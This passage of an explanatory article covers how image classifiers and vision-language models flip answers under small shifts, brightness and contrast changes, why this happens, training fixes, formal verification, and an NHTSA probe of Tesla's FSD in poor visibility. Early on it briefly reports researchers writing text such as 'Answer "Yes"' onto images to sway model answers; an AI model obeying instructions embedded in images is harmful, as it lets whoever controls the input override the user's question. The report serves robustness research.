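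Rosenfeld and colleagues say they turned random sampling off unless stated otherwise, which should make answers repeatable. They don't report repeating any queries to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to confirm this. They also tested these models on only 560 images. Both models are much older than GPT-5.5.

Adding a border or cropping the edges by up to 16 pixels had about the same effect as shifting. A much larger figure in the paper, that 93 per cent of images had at least one flip with GPT-4o, comes mostly from text such as 'Answer "Yes"' that the researchers wrote across the pictures. This alone affected 92 per cent of images. Such text is an attempt to influence the answer, so the result is weak evidence about benign transformations.

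Rewording the question also changed answers. Rosenfeld and colleagues had a language model write ten equivalent versions of each question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same answer to every version for about two thirds of the questions, and to every version and every change to the picture for only about half.

Stable answers were more often correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79 per cent of all questions correctly, and 88 per cent of those where its answer stayed the same under every change to the picture. Its stated probabilities also correlated strongly with stability, at 0.76. Jung and colleagues, by contrast, found that the probability gaps on the original picture hardly predicted which answers would flip. Answer length may explain the difference. Rosenfeld and colleagues asked for a letter, a word or a short phrase, while a model that reasons at length has many points where its text can diverge.

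Larger models were not more stable within the families that Wani and colleagues tested. Gemma-3-4B changed its answer on 47 per cent of images under at least one transformation, and Gemma-3-12B on 67 per cent, although the larger model was more accurate. These totals include answer changes caused by adding text to the images. They do not contradict the low flip rate of GPT-5.5, because it differs from the Gemma models in much more than size.

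Wani and colleagues also measured how much the network's internal numbers changed when its answer stayed the same. They compared the numbers for an original and an altered picture, and expressed the difference as a percentage of the typical difference between two unrelated pictures. The average difference was 4 per cent for sideways shifts, 9 per cent for rotations, and 78 per cent for text written on the picture.

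They describe this as hidden instability. The description fits the written text better than the benign changes, which produced small differences. Some internal change is also expected when the input changes, and it need not put the answer at risk. Rosenfeld and colleagues found larger internal changes when the answer flipped than when it did not, but Jung and colleagues found changes of nearly equal size in both cases, differing mainly in direction. The size of the internal change therefore does not reliably predict whether an answer will flip.

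### Why accuracy can stay level

Many tests report only how much a model's accuracy falls when the pictures change. That figure can hide most of the flips. Suppose a model answers questions about 100 images and gets 80 right. After a slight change of brightness, 5 right answers become wrong and 5 wrong answers become right:

| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
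| Right before | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Wrong before | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The accuracy is 80 per cent both times, although at least 10 answers have changed. There may be more flips among the 15 images that were wrong both times, because the model may have moved from one wrong answer to another. In general:

change in accuracy = (wrong to right − right to wrong) / number of images

flip rate = (wrong to right + right to wrong + wrong to a different wrong answer) / number of images

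The fall in accuracy cannot exceed the flip rate, but it can be far smaller. Wani and colleagues' transition counts for Qwen3-VL-2B show such a gap. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Change | Altered images | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy | Answers that moved between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift | 27,944 | 694 | 618 | −0.3 points | 4.7% |
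| Change of scale | 3,493 | 95 | 106 | +0.3 points | 5.8% |
| Rotation | 6,986 | 390 | 262 | −1.8 points | 9.3% |

Changing the scale made the model slightly more accurate, but nearly 6 per cent of its answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Someone who needs only good average accuracy could ignore this, but a doctor who sends the same scan twice with slightly different display settings would care about the individual answer.

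### Harmless dimming and upside-down pictures

In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) report results that look much more reassuring for brightness, and the difference between accuracy and flips helps to interpret them. The researchers applied 49 kinds of change, most at three strengths, to questions from two standard collections, MMBench and MMMU-Pro. MMBench depends heavily on the picture, while models can answer more of MMMU-Pro from the text alone.

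On MMBench, their mildest darkening lowered the average accuracy of the Qwen3-VL models by only 0.2 percentage points. It multiplied brightness by 0.7, which is about half a stop if applied directly to pixel values. With an exposure shift close to that, Jung and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B's answers flipped on 47.6 per cent of questions. Even strong JPEG compression lowered the Qwen models' accuracy by only 0.3 points.

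Several differences between the tests could explain this contrast. Saxena and colleagues used one altered copy per question at each setting instead of up to 15, and they reported accuracy, in which newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. Their questions were also easier for Qwen3-VL-8B, which got 90.2 per cent right on the original pictures, compared with 68.3 per cent in VISFLIP.

The form of the answer may also matter. The models replied with a single letter in the main test, but in a further test Saxena and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step first. On MMMU-Pro, its average loss over all the changes was then 3.1 points, compared with about 0.5 points (calculated from the published ratios) when it answered directly. On MMBench, the loss rose from about 2.5 to 3.2 points. This fits the idea that small differences have more opportunities to grow in longer answers.

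Changes that rearrange the picture reduced accuracy more than changes in lighting. The mildest setting of a blur that displaces pixels locally, as patterned glass does, lowered accuracy on MMBench by 8.1 points on average. Mirroring the picture top to bottom (a vertical flip) lowered it by 10.3 points, more than almost all of the other changes at their highest strength. The flip changed about 12 per cent of answers from right to wrong and 2 per cent from wrong to right.

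However, upside-down mirroring is a questionable example of a benign transformation. A camera rarely produces it by accident, it makes writing hard to read, and it changes the correct answer to any question about what is at the top of the picture. The loss shows that the models rely on the usual orientation, but some of the loss may be reasonable.

The tests that found brightness changes harmless also used only uniform changes at fixed settings. In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) searched for harmful lighting. They describe a scene's lighting as several lamps, each with a position, an intensity and a radius, and redraw the photograph under those lamps with IC-Light, an image-generating program. A search algorithm then adjusts the lamps to lower the probability that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, gives to the correct label, while penalising images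 that look too different from the original.

The resulting pictures reduced the performance of several CLIP models and of models that answer in text, including LLaVA-1.6 and BLIP-2. As with the searches on classifiers, the result doesn't show how often ordinary lighting would cause such errors. Redrawing a photograph may also change details other than the light, and the penalty limits these changes but doesn't rule them out.

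## Why do small changes alter the output, and does training remove the problem?

A network changes its answer when a transformation moves the scores by more than the margin. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms by which a small change can do this. The mechanisms can act together, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Keeping only every second value

Shifting a picture by one pixel can change a convolutional network's answer because of subsampling. To save computation, most networks discard every second output at several points. Without subsampling, the shift should only move the filter outputs by one pixel, because the network applies the same filters everywhere. Many networks end by averaging over all positions, so their answers should then stay the same.

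Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, illustrates the effect with a row of eight pixels:

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

A common type of layer, max-pooling, first replaces each value with the larger of itself and its right-hand neighbour. If the row wraps around at the end, this gives:

0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1

The layer then keeps every second value. In the original position it keeps 0, 1, 0, 1, but after a one-pixel shift it keeps the other four values, which are all 1:

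| | Original position | Shifted by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Every second value | 0, 1, 0, 1 (average 0.5) | 1, 1, 1, 1 (average 1) |
| Every second value after blurring | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 (average 0.75) | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 (average 0.75) |

This effect is called aliasing. The samples are too far apart to capture such a fine pattern, so a false, coarser one appears instead. Aliasing also makes wheels seem to turn backwards in films. The standard remedy in signal processing, anti-aliasing, is to blur before subsampling. In the second row of the table, each value first becomes a weighted average of itself (weight ½) and its two neighbours (weight ¼ each), and the two averages then match.

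Experiments confirm that subsampling causes the problem. Zhang found that the internal values of a VGG network moved exactly with the picture up to the first subsampling step. After that step, they did so only when the shift was a multiple of two pixels, and each further subsampling step doubled that number. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, trained a small network without any subsampling on CIFAR-10. Shifts did not affect its answers, and it was about 80 per cent accurate, similar to a network with subsampling. For large pictures, however, leaving out subsampling takes too much computation.

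Zhang's blurring takes little computation but helps less. With ResNet-50, it raised the share of ImageNet pictures for which the network classifies two differently shifted copies the same way by up to 2.1 percentage points, while doubling the number of layers raised it by 0.6. Blurring also raised accuracy on unaltered pictures by 0.7 to 0.9 points and lowered the average flip probability on ImageNet-P from 7.9 to 6.9 per cent.

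Blurring only partly solves the problem because the ReLUs that follow can make the values depend on position again. In an example adapted from Azulay and Weiss, blurring and subsampling turn a single bright pixel into (0, 4, 4, 0) or, after a one-pixel shift, into (1, 6, 1, 0). Both lists sum to 8. If the next layer subtracts 5 from each value and applies a ReLU, the first list becomes all zeros and the second becomes (0, 1, 0, 0).

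Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many systems, have a related weakness. They divide the picture into a grid of patches, so a shift changes which pixels share a patch. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) describes vision transformers as more sensitive to small shifts than standard convolutional networks and proposes a design that avoids aliasing. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) instead runs an unchanged network several times per picture, with the grid in different positions, and combines the predictions.

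### The habits of photographers

Developers usually train image networks on random crops of each picture, so the network sees the same object in many positions. Azulay and Weiss argue that this teaches the network to ignore shifts only in pictures resembling the training set, because training penalises errors only on those pictures.

ImageNet's pictures are a biased sample of what a camera might record. Almost all its photographs of Tibetan terriers, for example, are close-ups with the dog's face in the centre. To test whether such biases matter, Azulay and Weiss used the internal values of a ResNet-50 to measure how closely each test picture resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for the most typical pictures, but did so nearly 30 per cent of the time for the least typical.

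Unusual pictures probably also have smaller margins, which alone would make flips more common. But the probability of the network's first choice changed more on these pictures, so small margins are probably not the whole explanation.

Bias in exposure could have a similar effect. Cameras set the exposure automatically, and people tend to delete pictures that come out too dark, so a network trained on the remaining pictures gets few poorly exposed examples. Azulay and Weiss studied only framing, however, and did not test this explanation.

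### Fine detail and broad patterns

Any picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies forming the broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies forming the fine detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures with either the high or the low frequencies removed. Networks reached over 30 per cent accuracy on pictures that looked like blobs of colour, and about 50 per cent on pictures with only fine detail that people can hardly see. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1 per cent.

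Both kinds of information therefore help to identify objects, and ordinary training does not penalize a network for relying on the easily disturbed kind. When Yin and colleagues added single wave patterns to test pictures, an ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies.

They then compared three ways of training a network on CIFAR-10: ordinary training, training with random noise added to the pictures, and training with AutoAugment, a varied mix of transformations from which they had removed brightness and contrast changes. The table shows accuracy on altered test pictures, averaged over five levels of severity.

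| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Training with noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 78.3% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% | 96.4% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 95.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 94.6% |

Training with noise made the network far better on noisy pictures and far worse under contrast changes and fog. Yin and colleagues explain this by frequency. Random noise disturbs fine detail more than broad patterns, relative to how strong each is in natural pictures, so a network trained on it comes to rely on the broad patterns. A contrast change mostly affects those, as the formula from the first section shows:

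altered pixel − original pixel = (c − 1) · (x − m)

The difference is a scaled copy of the picture itself, and natural pictures consist mostly of low frequencies.

But frequency doesn't explain everything. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. This should have helped, but accuracy at the harshest fog level fell from 74 to 46 per cent. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies to which a network is sensitive depend on its data, training method and design.

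A related hypothesis is that networks identify objects more by surface texture than by shape, and that weather and image compression easily distort texture. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, tested whether vision-language models rely on texture in this way. LLaVA-NEXT identified 67.5 per cent of objects in ordinary pictures, 65.2 per cent when patches of the picture were shuffled, and 52.4 per cent in outline drawings. Accuracy fell much less with shuffling, which breaks up shape, than with outlines, which preserve it, and this suggests that the model relies more on texture. But outlines also remove colour and background, which may explain part of the drop.

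Neither explanation covers a uniform change of brightness very well, because such a change preserves all differences between pixels, and therefore all texture and fine detail, except where pixel values are clipped.

### Many small changes in the same direction

A brightness change may be tiny at each pixel, but it moves all pixels the same way. Suppose that a unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of n pixels. Adding b to every pixel changes the sum by

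b · (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where the w's are the weights. If positive and negative weights balance, nothing happens. If they don't, the small changes add up. The following table shows this for an invented unit with 1,024 pixels, each of which changes by 0.02:

| Change to the pixels | All weights 0.01 | Half the weights 0.01, half −0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| All brighter by 0.02 | 0.205 | 0 |
| Each randomly lighter or darker by 0.02 | typically about 0.006 | typically about 0.006 |
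| Each in the direction that raises the sum | 0.205 | 0.205 |

With equal weights, the brightness change has as much effect as the worst possible attack, and about 32 times the typical effect of random noise of the same size. With balanced weights, the brightness change has no effect, but the attack has as much effect as before. The three-pixel network in the first section contains both cases, because the weights for class A's score cancel and those for class B's do not.

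A contrast change is harder to cancel. It shifts the weighted sum by (c − 1) times the unit's response to the pattern x − m, so it affects every unit that responds to that pattern.

The arithmetic is certain, but it doesn't show how much this effect contributes to real flips. Comparing an ordinary network with one whose first-layer weights are forced to sum to zero would help measure that. From the available figures, trained networks seem to compensate for most of the effect. In Yin and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, brightness changes lowered accuracy from 76.2 to 69.8 per cent, and contrast changes lowered it to 44.5 per cent. A small remaining effect may still matter for vision-language models, whose answers can diverge wherever two possible next words are almost equally probable.

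### Training on altered pictures

The most direct cure is augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the pictures to the training set. Training on a single kind of distortion often teaches the network to handle only that kind. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, therefore use many random combinations. Their program applies one to three random operations, such as a rotation, to a picture. It does this three times, blends the three results, and blends the outcome with the original. Training then minimises

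classification error on the original + λ · (disagreement between the predictions for the original and two blended copies)

The disagreement term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero when the three lists of class probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The constant λ sets its weight.

The researchers left out every operation that overlaps with ImageNet-C, including brightness and contrast changes, so the test shows whether the benefit carries over to unfamiliar changes. The results for ResNet-50 are as follows, with the last four rows calculated from the published ratios to AlexNet:

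| | Ordinary training | AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| Error on unaltered pictures | 23.9% | 22.4% |
| mCE on ImageNet-C | 80.6 | 68.4 |
| Error under contrast changes | 67% | 49% |
| Error under brightness changes | 37% | 33% |
| Flip probability per brightness step | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Flip probability per one-pixel shift | 4.7% | 2.8% |

The improvement comes with no loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. But over 30 one-pixel shifts, the network's answer still changes about 0.8 times per photograph on average.

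In the same comparison, Zhang's anti-aliased ResNet-50 has an mCE of 73.4, but blurring accounts for only 3 of the 7 points by which it improves on ordinary training. Hendrycks and colleagues used Zhang's pretrained network instead of training it themselves, and Zhang's own version without blurring scored 76.4.

Whether the benefit of training on altered pictures carries over depends on the alterations used and on what is tested. Yin and colleagues trained networks on all corruptions except one, then tested them on the one left out. These networks did better than ordinarily trained ones on 12 of 13 corruptions, but on brightness, accuracy fell from 94.9 to 94.1 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues combined AugMix with training on pictures repainted in artistic styles, which lowered the mCE further, to 64.9. But the error on unaltered pictures rose to 25.2 per cent, and the mean flip rate on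 ImageNet-P rose from 37.4 to 38.9.

### Larger networks and more data

Scores on ImageNet-C have improved a great deal since ResNet-50's 76.7. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) reports 42.5 for its network CPolyNeXt-L and 42.6 for the larger CAFormer-B36. Lower is better in this comparison, as is usual for the mCE. If these are mCE scores, the two networks make little more than half as many errors as ResNet-50, relative to AlexNet. *DINOv3* (2025), which describes a large general-purpose image model from Meta, claims the best robustness on ImageNet-C among the models it compares.

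Averages like these can hide large differences between corruptions. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, correctly classified 55.0 per cent of ImageNet-C pictures under brightness changes but only 17.6 per cent under contrast changes. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested two small transformers, modified to run faster, on a different set of corruptions at the harshest level. The transformers' accuracy ranged from about 18 to 67 per cent depending on the corruption.

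*SwordBench* (2026) leaves the harshest level of ImageNet-C out of its tests because the corruption often hides the object.

Vision-language models are trained on far more varied images than the classifiers of the 2010s were. Chandhok and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that these models are "fairly robust to many common corruptions", presumably because such effects are frequent in the training data. They based this claim on earlier work and did not test it. Their experiment used noise, blur and snow, which they chose because the models handle them less well. These corruptions lowered accuracy at naming common objects from 94.1 to 87.3 per cent for LLaVA-NEXT and from 90.2 to 87.4 per cent for LLaVA-1.5.

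The remark is compatible with the flips that Jung and colleagues found in 2026. Naming a common object is easier than solving a physics problem with several steps, and accuracy can stay stable while many individual answers change. High accuracy also does not guarantee robustness. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a test with 14 corruptions in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated.

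Scores for vision-language models are also hard to compare with those for ImageNet classifiers, because the baselines differ. Saxena and colleagues give Qwen3-VL-30B an mCE of 62.9 on MMBench, close to ResNeXt-101's 62.2 on ImageNet-C. But the ImageNet-C baseline is AlexNet, while theirs is Gemma-3-12B, which answers 85.3 per cent of the unaltered questions correctly.

### Adjusting the network while it runs

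Test-time adaptation changes a network during use, based on the unlabelled pictures it receives. Some layers rescale their values using averages recorded during training, which no longer fit if, for example, all incoming pictures are darker than the training pictures. The simplest version of adaptation replaces those averages with averages from the current batch. A method called TENT also adjusts some of the network's constants to make its predictions more confident.

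*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compared such methods on 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10, each at five severity levels. Updating the averages alone raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, and TENT raised it by 13.3, so most of the benefit came from correcting a shift that the whole batch shared.

This requires a batch of pictures with the same problem. Adapting to each picture separately avoids this requirement but can be slow. One method that does so, MEMO, took 508 seconds to process 10,000 small pictures in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), compared with 3.4 seconds for the unadapted network. For CLIP, the best method in *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation* raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C only from 25.7 to 26.3 per cent, and it lowered accuracy under contrast changes from 17.6 to 17.3 per cent.

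Adaptation can also make answers less stable. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search* (2025) points out that with some methods, a prediction depends on the order in which pictures arrive. An identical picture could therefore receive different answers on different days.

### What a low average leaves open

All these fixes aim mainly to lower the average failure rate, and several succeed. But an average doesn't show how many images are safe at every setting in a range.

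Suppose a network classifies 100 unaltered pictures correctly, and brightness changes within some range cause errors 5 per cent of the time. The network might fail on the same 5 pictures at almost every setting and get the other 95 right throughout. Or it might fail on each picture in one twentieth of the range, with that twentieth differing from picture to picture. The average error is 5 per cent in both cases, but the certified accuracy could be as high as 95 per cent in the first and would be 0 in the second.

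Training can also target the worst case directly by using pictures whose pixels a program has altered to cause errors. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, this adversarial training helped protect against the worst changes to individual pixels, but it reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures from 96 to 87 per cent and accuracy under contrast changes from 82 to 77 per cent. Other training methods aim to make a network easier to verify, but each network must still be checked after training to see whether it keeps its answer throughout a range of changes.

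## Why prove a named property rather than test more images?

None of the training methods described so far shows that a given network keeps its answer throughout a range of brightness. Some researchers therefore want to prove specific properties of a network once its training is complete. Put together from several works, their case runs as follows:

1. Accuracy on a test set does not state what a system must do.
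2. Engineers can state some requirements exactly, for example that a network reads a runway sign the same way at every exposure within a given range.
3. A program can check a network against such a statement, even though nobody can define "recognise signs correctly".
4. A range contains more settings than any test tries, so a network can pass the test and still fail at a setting in between.
5. Where failures are costly, developers should therefore prove such properties and not only test on more pictures.

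### What a test score leaves open

The traditional measure of a classifier's correctness is its risk, the probability that it misclassifies an image of the kind it will meet:

risk = sum over all images of (probability of meeting the image) × (1 if the network is wrong, 0 if it is right)

A test set estimates this average. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) instead ask whether changes to the image can alter an individual decision.

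Suppose two networks each misread 100 of 10,000 pictures of signs, and 200 of the pictures show signs at dusk. The first network makes errors equally often in all conditions, so it misreads about 2 of the dusk pictures. The second misreads 100 of the dusk pictures and no others. Both are 99 per cent accurate, but the second misreads half of the dusk pictures.

In the DeepMind post *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) define a bug as behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification. If the specification requires only 99 per cent accuracy, the second network has no bug.

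Someone who prefers testing could report accuracy at dusk separately, which would expose the problem in this example. But they would first have to decide that the system must work at dusk, which is already a requirement. The example therefore supports stating requirements, but it doesn't show whether testing or proof is the better way to check them.

Goodfellow and Papernot thought in 2017 that testing on naturally occurring inputs was enough for traditional uses of machine learning, and that only security guarantees needed verification. By that reasoning, testing is enough for ordinary changes in lighting. This is reasonable for a program that sorts holiday photographs, but Kohli and colleagues argue that even very small failure probabilities are unacceptable in autonomous systems, because a single mistake may have large consequences.

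Testing takes many cases to show that failures are very rare. If n randomly chosen cases produce no failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below one in a million therefore takes about three million cases without a failure, and the result holds only for conditions like those in the test. In *Formal Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Urban similarly objects that probabilistic guarantees cannot ensure an acceptable failure rate under any circumstances.

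### Stating and checking one requirement

In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a short program for computing factorials always finishes and gives the right result. Albarghouthi calls this functional correctness, meaning that the program correctly computes a mathematically defined function. Recognising objects in pictures has no such definition, so we can only try to prove narrower properties of image networks.

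Albarghouthi gives several examples of narrower properties. A network that controls a robot should never exceed a speed limit. A network that helps aircraft avoid collisions should turn right if another aircraft approaches from the left. A network that describes scenes should never report that A is on top of B, B on top of C, and C on top of A. Stating that last rule doesn't require defining what the objects look like.

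The runway-sign requirement takes this form for a picture x that a person has read:

for every e between −0.5 and 0.5, the margin on clip(2^e · x) is positive.

Here e is the exposure shift in stops, and clip limits each pixel to the range from 0 to 1. The statement is exact, but someone has to choose the picture, the formula, the range of exposures, and what counts as the same answer. Huang and colleagues leave the choice of changes to the user, who knows the application. They also assume that a person would give every image in the chosen set the same label. If half a stop of extra light washes out the lettering on a pale sign, this assumption is false, and the specification requires the network to read an illegible sign. Kohli and colleagues acknowledge that correct behaviour is often hard to specify precisely.

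Huang and colleagues showed that a program can check such statements. Their tool, DLV, searches a set of altered images for one that the network classifies differently. Under their assumptions about the search steps, it finds such an image if one exists. They applied it to networks for handwritten digits, small colour photographs, German traffic signs and ImageNet. Among the small photographs, it found slightly altered cars that the network classified as a bird, a frog, an aeroplane and a horse. The researchers did not have to define "car", because they only compared the network's classifications before and after the change.

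Each proof covers a single image, so proofs can replace testing that image at more transformation settings, but they can't replace testing on more scenes. Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Safety verification for deep neural networks*, likewise treats the safety of individual decisions as one part of a complex assurance process.

### A line of images or a ball of images

Huang and colleagues mention scratches, weather, camera angle and lighting as changes that should not affect a network's answer. In their formal definitions, however, they simplify the set of allowed images to those within a fixed distance of the original. The pixel-wise ball is one such set. For everyday variation, a named transformation is usually the better choice, mainly because of the size of the changes.

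Kohli and colleagues give an example in which a network labels a picture of a sloth "race car" after each pixel changes by at most 0.0078, or about two grey levels out of 255. Half a stop of extra exposure, applied directly to the pixels, raises a pixel value of 0.7 to 0.99. That change is about 37 times as large, yet a person would normally still recognise the sloth. A proof that covers only changes of up to 0.0078 per pixel therefore gives almost no assurance about changes in exposure.

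Enlarging the ball doesn't help. A ball that covers half a stop would have to let every pixel change by up to 0.29. If a set of signs all have letters of brightness 0.75 on a background of 0.25, changing each pixel by 0.25 turns every sign into the same flat grey of 0.5, so the balls around them all contain the same blank picture. A network that is robust on every ball would have to give that picture the label of every sign at once, which is impossible. The exposure range also contains large changes, but it scales all the pixels by the same factor, so the letters remain visible except where clipping removes them.

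A named transformation also has far fewer parameters than the pixel-wise ball, and a result about it is easier to use. A manufacturer can state that a camera system should work within half a stop of its normal exposure, and engineers can compare that range with the exposures they measure in service. If the verifier finds a violation at +0.32 stops, the engineers can photograph a sign at that setting and see whether the error occurs. A violation in the ball is typically a pattern of tiny changes that no camera adjustment would reproduce.

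The ball has the advantage of covering small changes that nobody thought to name, including sensor noise. A proof about brightness alone doesn't cover noise, and it gives no protection against an attacker who can alter individual pixels. Two photographs taken a second apart usually differ in both brightness and noise. A specification can cover both by allowing a large brightness shift plus a very small independent change at each pixel, though this brings back the large number of dimensions.

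### Would a fine grid of tests do as well?

Kohli and colleagues argue that testing cannot guarantee a system's behaviour, because the number of possible changes to an image is astronomical. That is true when each pixel can change independently by a small amount, but a brightness change has only one parameter, and a computer can try a thousand values of it in moments.

The evidence that tests mislead is also less worrying for brightness. Many networks that seemed robust to weak attacks had essentially no accuracy under stronger ones, but those attacks searched among changes to thousands of separate pixels, where a search can easily miss the worst case. Brightness has only one parameter, so a search is much less likely to miss a failure.

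Whether a grid of tests can prove anything depends on how fast the margin can change between the tested settings. Suppose that it changes by at most L for each unit of b, and that the tested settings are a distance d apart. If every setting in the range lies within d/2 of a tested one, its margin is lower than the tested margin by at most L · d/2. The tests therefore prove the whole range if

every tested margin > L · d/2.

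(If the tests include both ends of the range, it is enough that the margins at any two neighbouring settings add up to more than L · d.)

In the three-pixel network from the first section, L is 24, because a shift of b adds 3b to the sum of the pixels and class B's score changes by at most 8 times that amount. Five tests, at b = −0.08, −0.04, 0, 0.04 and 0.08, cover the range from −0.1 to 0.1 with d = 0.04. They would prove the property over that range if every margin exceeded 0.48, but the test at 0.04 gives a margin of −0.36, which shows the failure.

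The next example shows why L itself needs a proof. Keep class A's score and change class B's, with s as the sum of the pixels:

score B = 200 · ReLU(s − 1.62) − 400 · ReLU(s − 1.626) + 200 · ReLU(s − 1.632)

This network misclassifies the picture only for b between 0.041 and 0.043. A tester who tries every hundredth from −0.1 to 0.1 runs 21 tests and gets a margin of 0.6 each time. Because the margin never changes, the tester would estimate L as zero and wrongly conclude that the range is safe. The true L is 600, so tests 0.01 apart would prove the range safe only if every margin exceeded 3.

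With a proved L, one can calculate how many tests are enough. The following table assumes brightness shifts from −0.1 to 0.1, a margin of 0.6 at every tested setting, and tests in the middle of equal intervals:

| Source of L | L | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original three-pixel network | 24 | 5 |
| Version with the narrow failure | 600 | 101 |
| Ten layers, each enlarging a change at most fivefold | 9.8 million | 1.6 million |
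| Twenty such layers | 95 trillion | 16 trillion |

The last two rows use the simplest way to prove an L for a deep network, which is to multiply together the most that each layer can enlarge a change in its input. The resulting L is valid but often far too high, because the layers may not all reach their maximums on the same picture. To prove a lower L, a tester who wants a guarantee from the grid has to work out which ReLUs can be active anywhere in each interval, which is the kind of calculation a verifier makes.

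Huang and colleagues face the same difficulty in their search. Trying finitely many images is exhaustive only if no change of class can go undetected between two neighbouring ones, and they justify this assumption by noting that digital images have discrete pixel values. For brightness shifts by whole grey levels, one can try every setting without needing L.

For brightness alone, a dense grid may find nearly every failure that matters. The failure in the second example occupies 1 per cent of the range, or about half a grey level. Testers can also improve on an even grid by searching where failures seem likely. Kohli and colleagues describe such searches on reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error. The searches found failures in minutes that would otherwise have taken days to find or gone unnoticed. Some agents that matched average human performance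 in navigation tasks failed completely on surprisingly simple mazes.

Proof has a clearer advantage over testing when several parameters vary together. A hundred settings each for brightness, contrast and gamma make a million combinations per picture. Testing them all on the 1,145 Airbus pictures that the network classified correctly would take about 32 hours at 10,000 pictures a second. A fourth parameter with a hundred settings would raise this to more than four months. The tests would still not prove the property for settings between those tested without a limit on how fast the margin changes with each parameter.

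### Glare, fog and dust

Proving that an answer stays the same makes sense only if the altered picture still contains the information needed for that answer. A US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that observes the road only through cameras, concerns conditions in which the pictures may lack that information.

On 18 March 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration upgraded a 2024 preliminary inquiry to an engineering analysis. According to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency also plans to examine six more recent incidents.

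FSD allegedly fails to detect when poor visibility has degraded its performance and to warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In several crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes.

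In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for test results and design records by 12 August (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It later gave the company until 23 September to answer a question about changes that reduce false alarms (NHTSA, 2026). In October, Digital Trends still described the investigation as current (*Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, 2026). The concerns remain allegations unless the agency establishes a defect.

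Fog shows why proving an unchanged answer would not be enough. It dims the light from the scene and adds scattered light of its own. A simple model is

foggy pixel = t · x + (1 − t) · a

where a is the brightness of the fog and t is the share of the scene's light that gets through. This is the contrast formula with c = t and m = a. Suppose a vehicle has a brightness of 0.3 and the road behind it 0.5. At t = 0.8 they differ by 0.16, or about 41 grey levels, so a person can see the vehicle, and a proof that the network also detects it would be useful. At t = 0.01 they differ by about half a grey level, which sensor noise would easily hide.

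In fog this thick, the camera records practically the same picture whether or not the vehicle is there. A network that still answered "vehicle" would have to give the same answer for an empty road in equally thick fog. It would satisfy the specification for the picture with the vehicle, but it would be useless for driving.

Glare can fall on either side of this limit. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that a vehicle "cannot clear", and notes that exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera. In its summary closing the preliminary inquiry, NHTSA reports that Tesla has publicly claimed that a technique called direct photon-counting eliminates the degradation from glare. If the camera can preserve the detail, the remaining variation resembles an exposure change, and a proof makes sense. If sunlight saturates the pixels, the detail is missing from the image.

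When too little information remains, the system should warn the driver. Engineers could state part of this requirement exactly too, for example by requiring a detector to report poor visibility on a given picture for every t below 0.1. But a detector that always reports poor visibility would meet that requirement, so they would also have to limit false alarms in clear conditions.

The warning must also come early enough for the driver to react. NHTSA asks Tesla how long the system takes to detect poor visibility after the first sign of it, and then to alert the driver. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Whether a warning works in time depends on the car's speed, a sequence of images and the driver's attention, and a specification about a single image includes none of these.

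## How is robustness to brightness and contrast proved?

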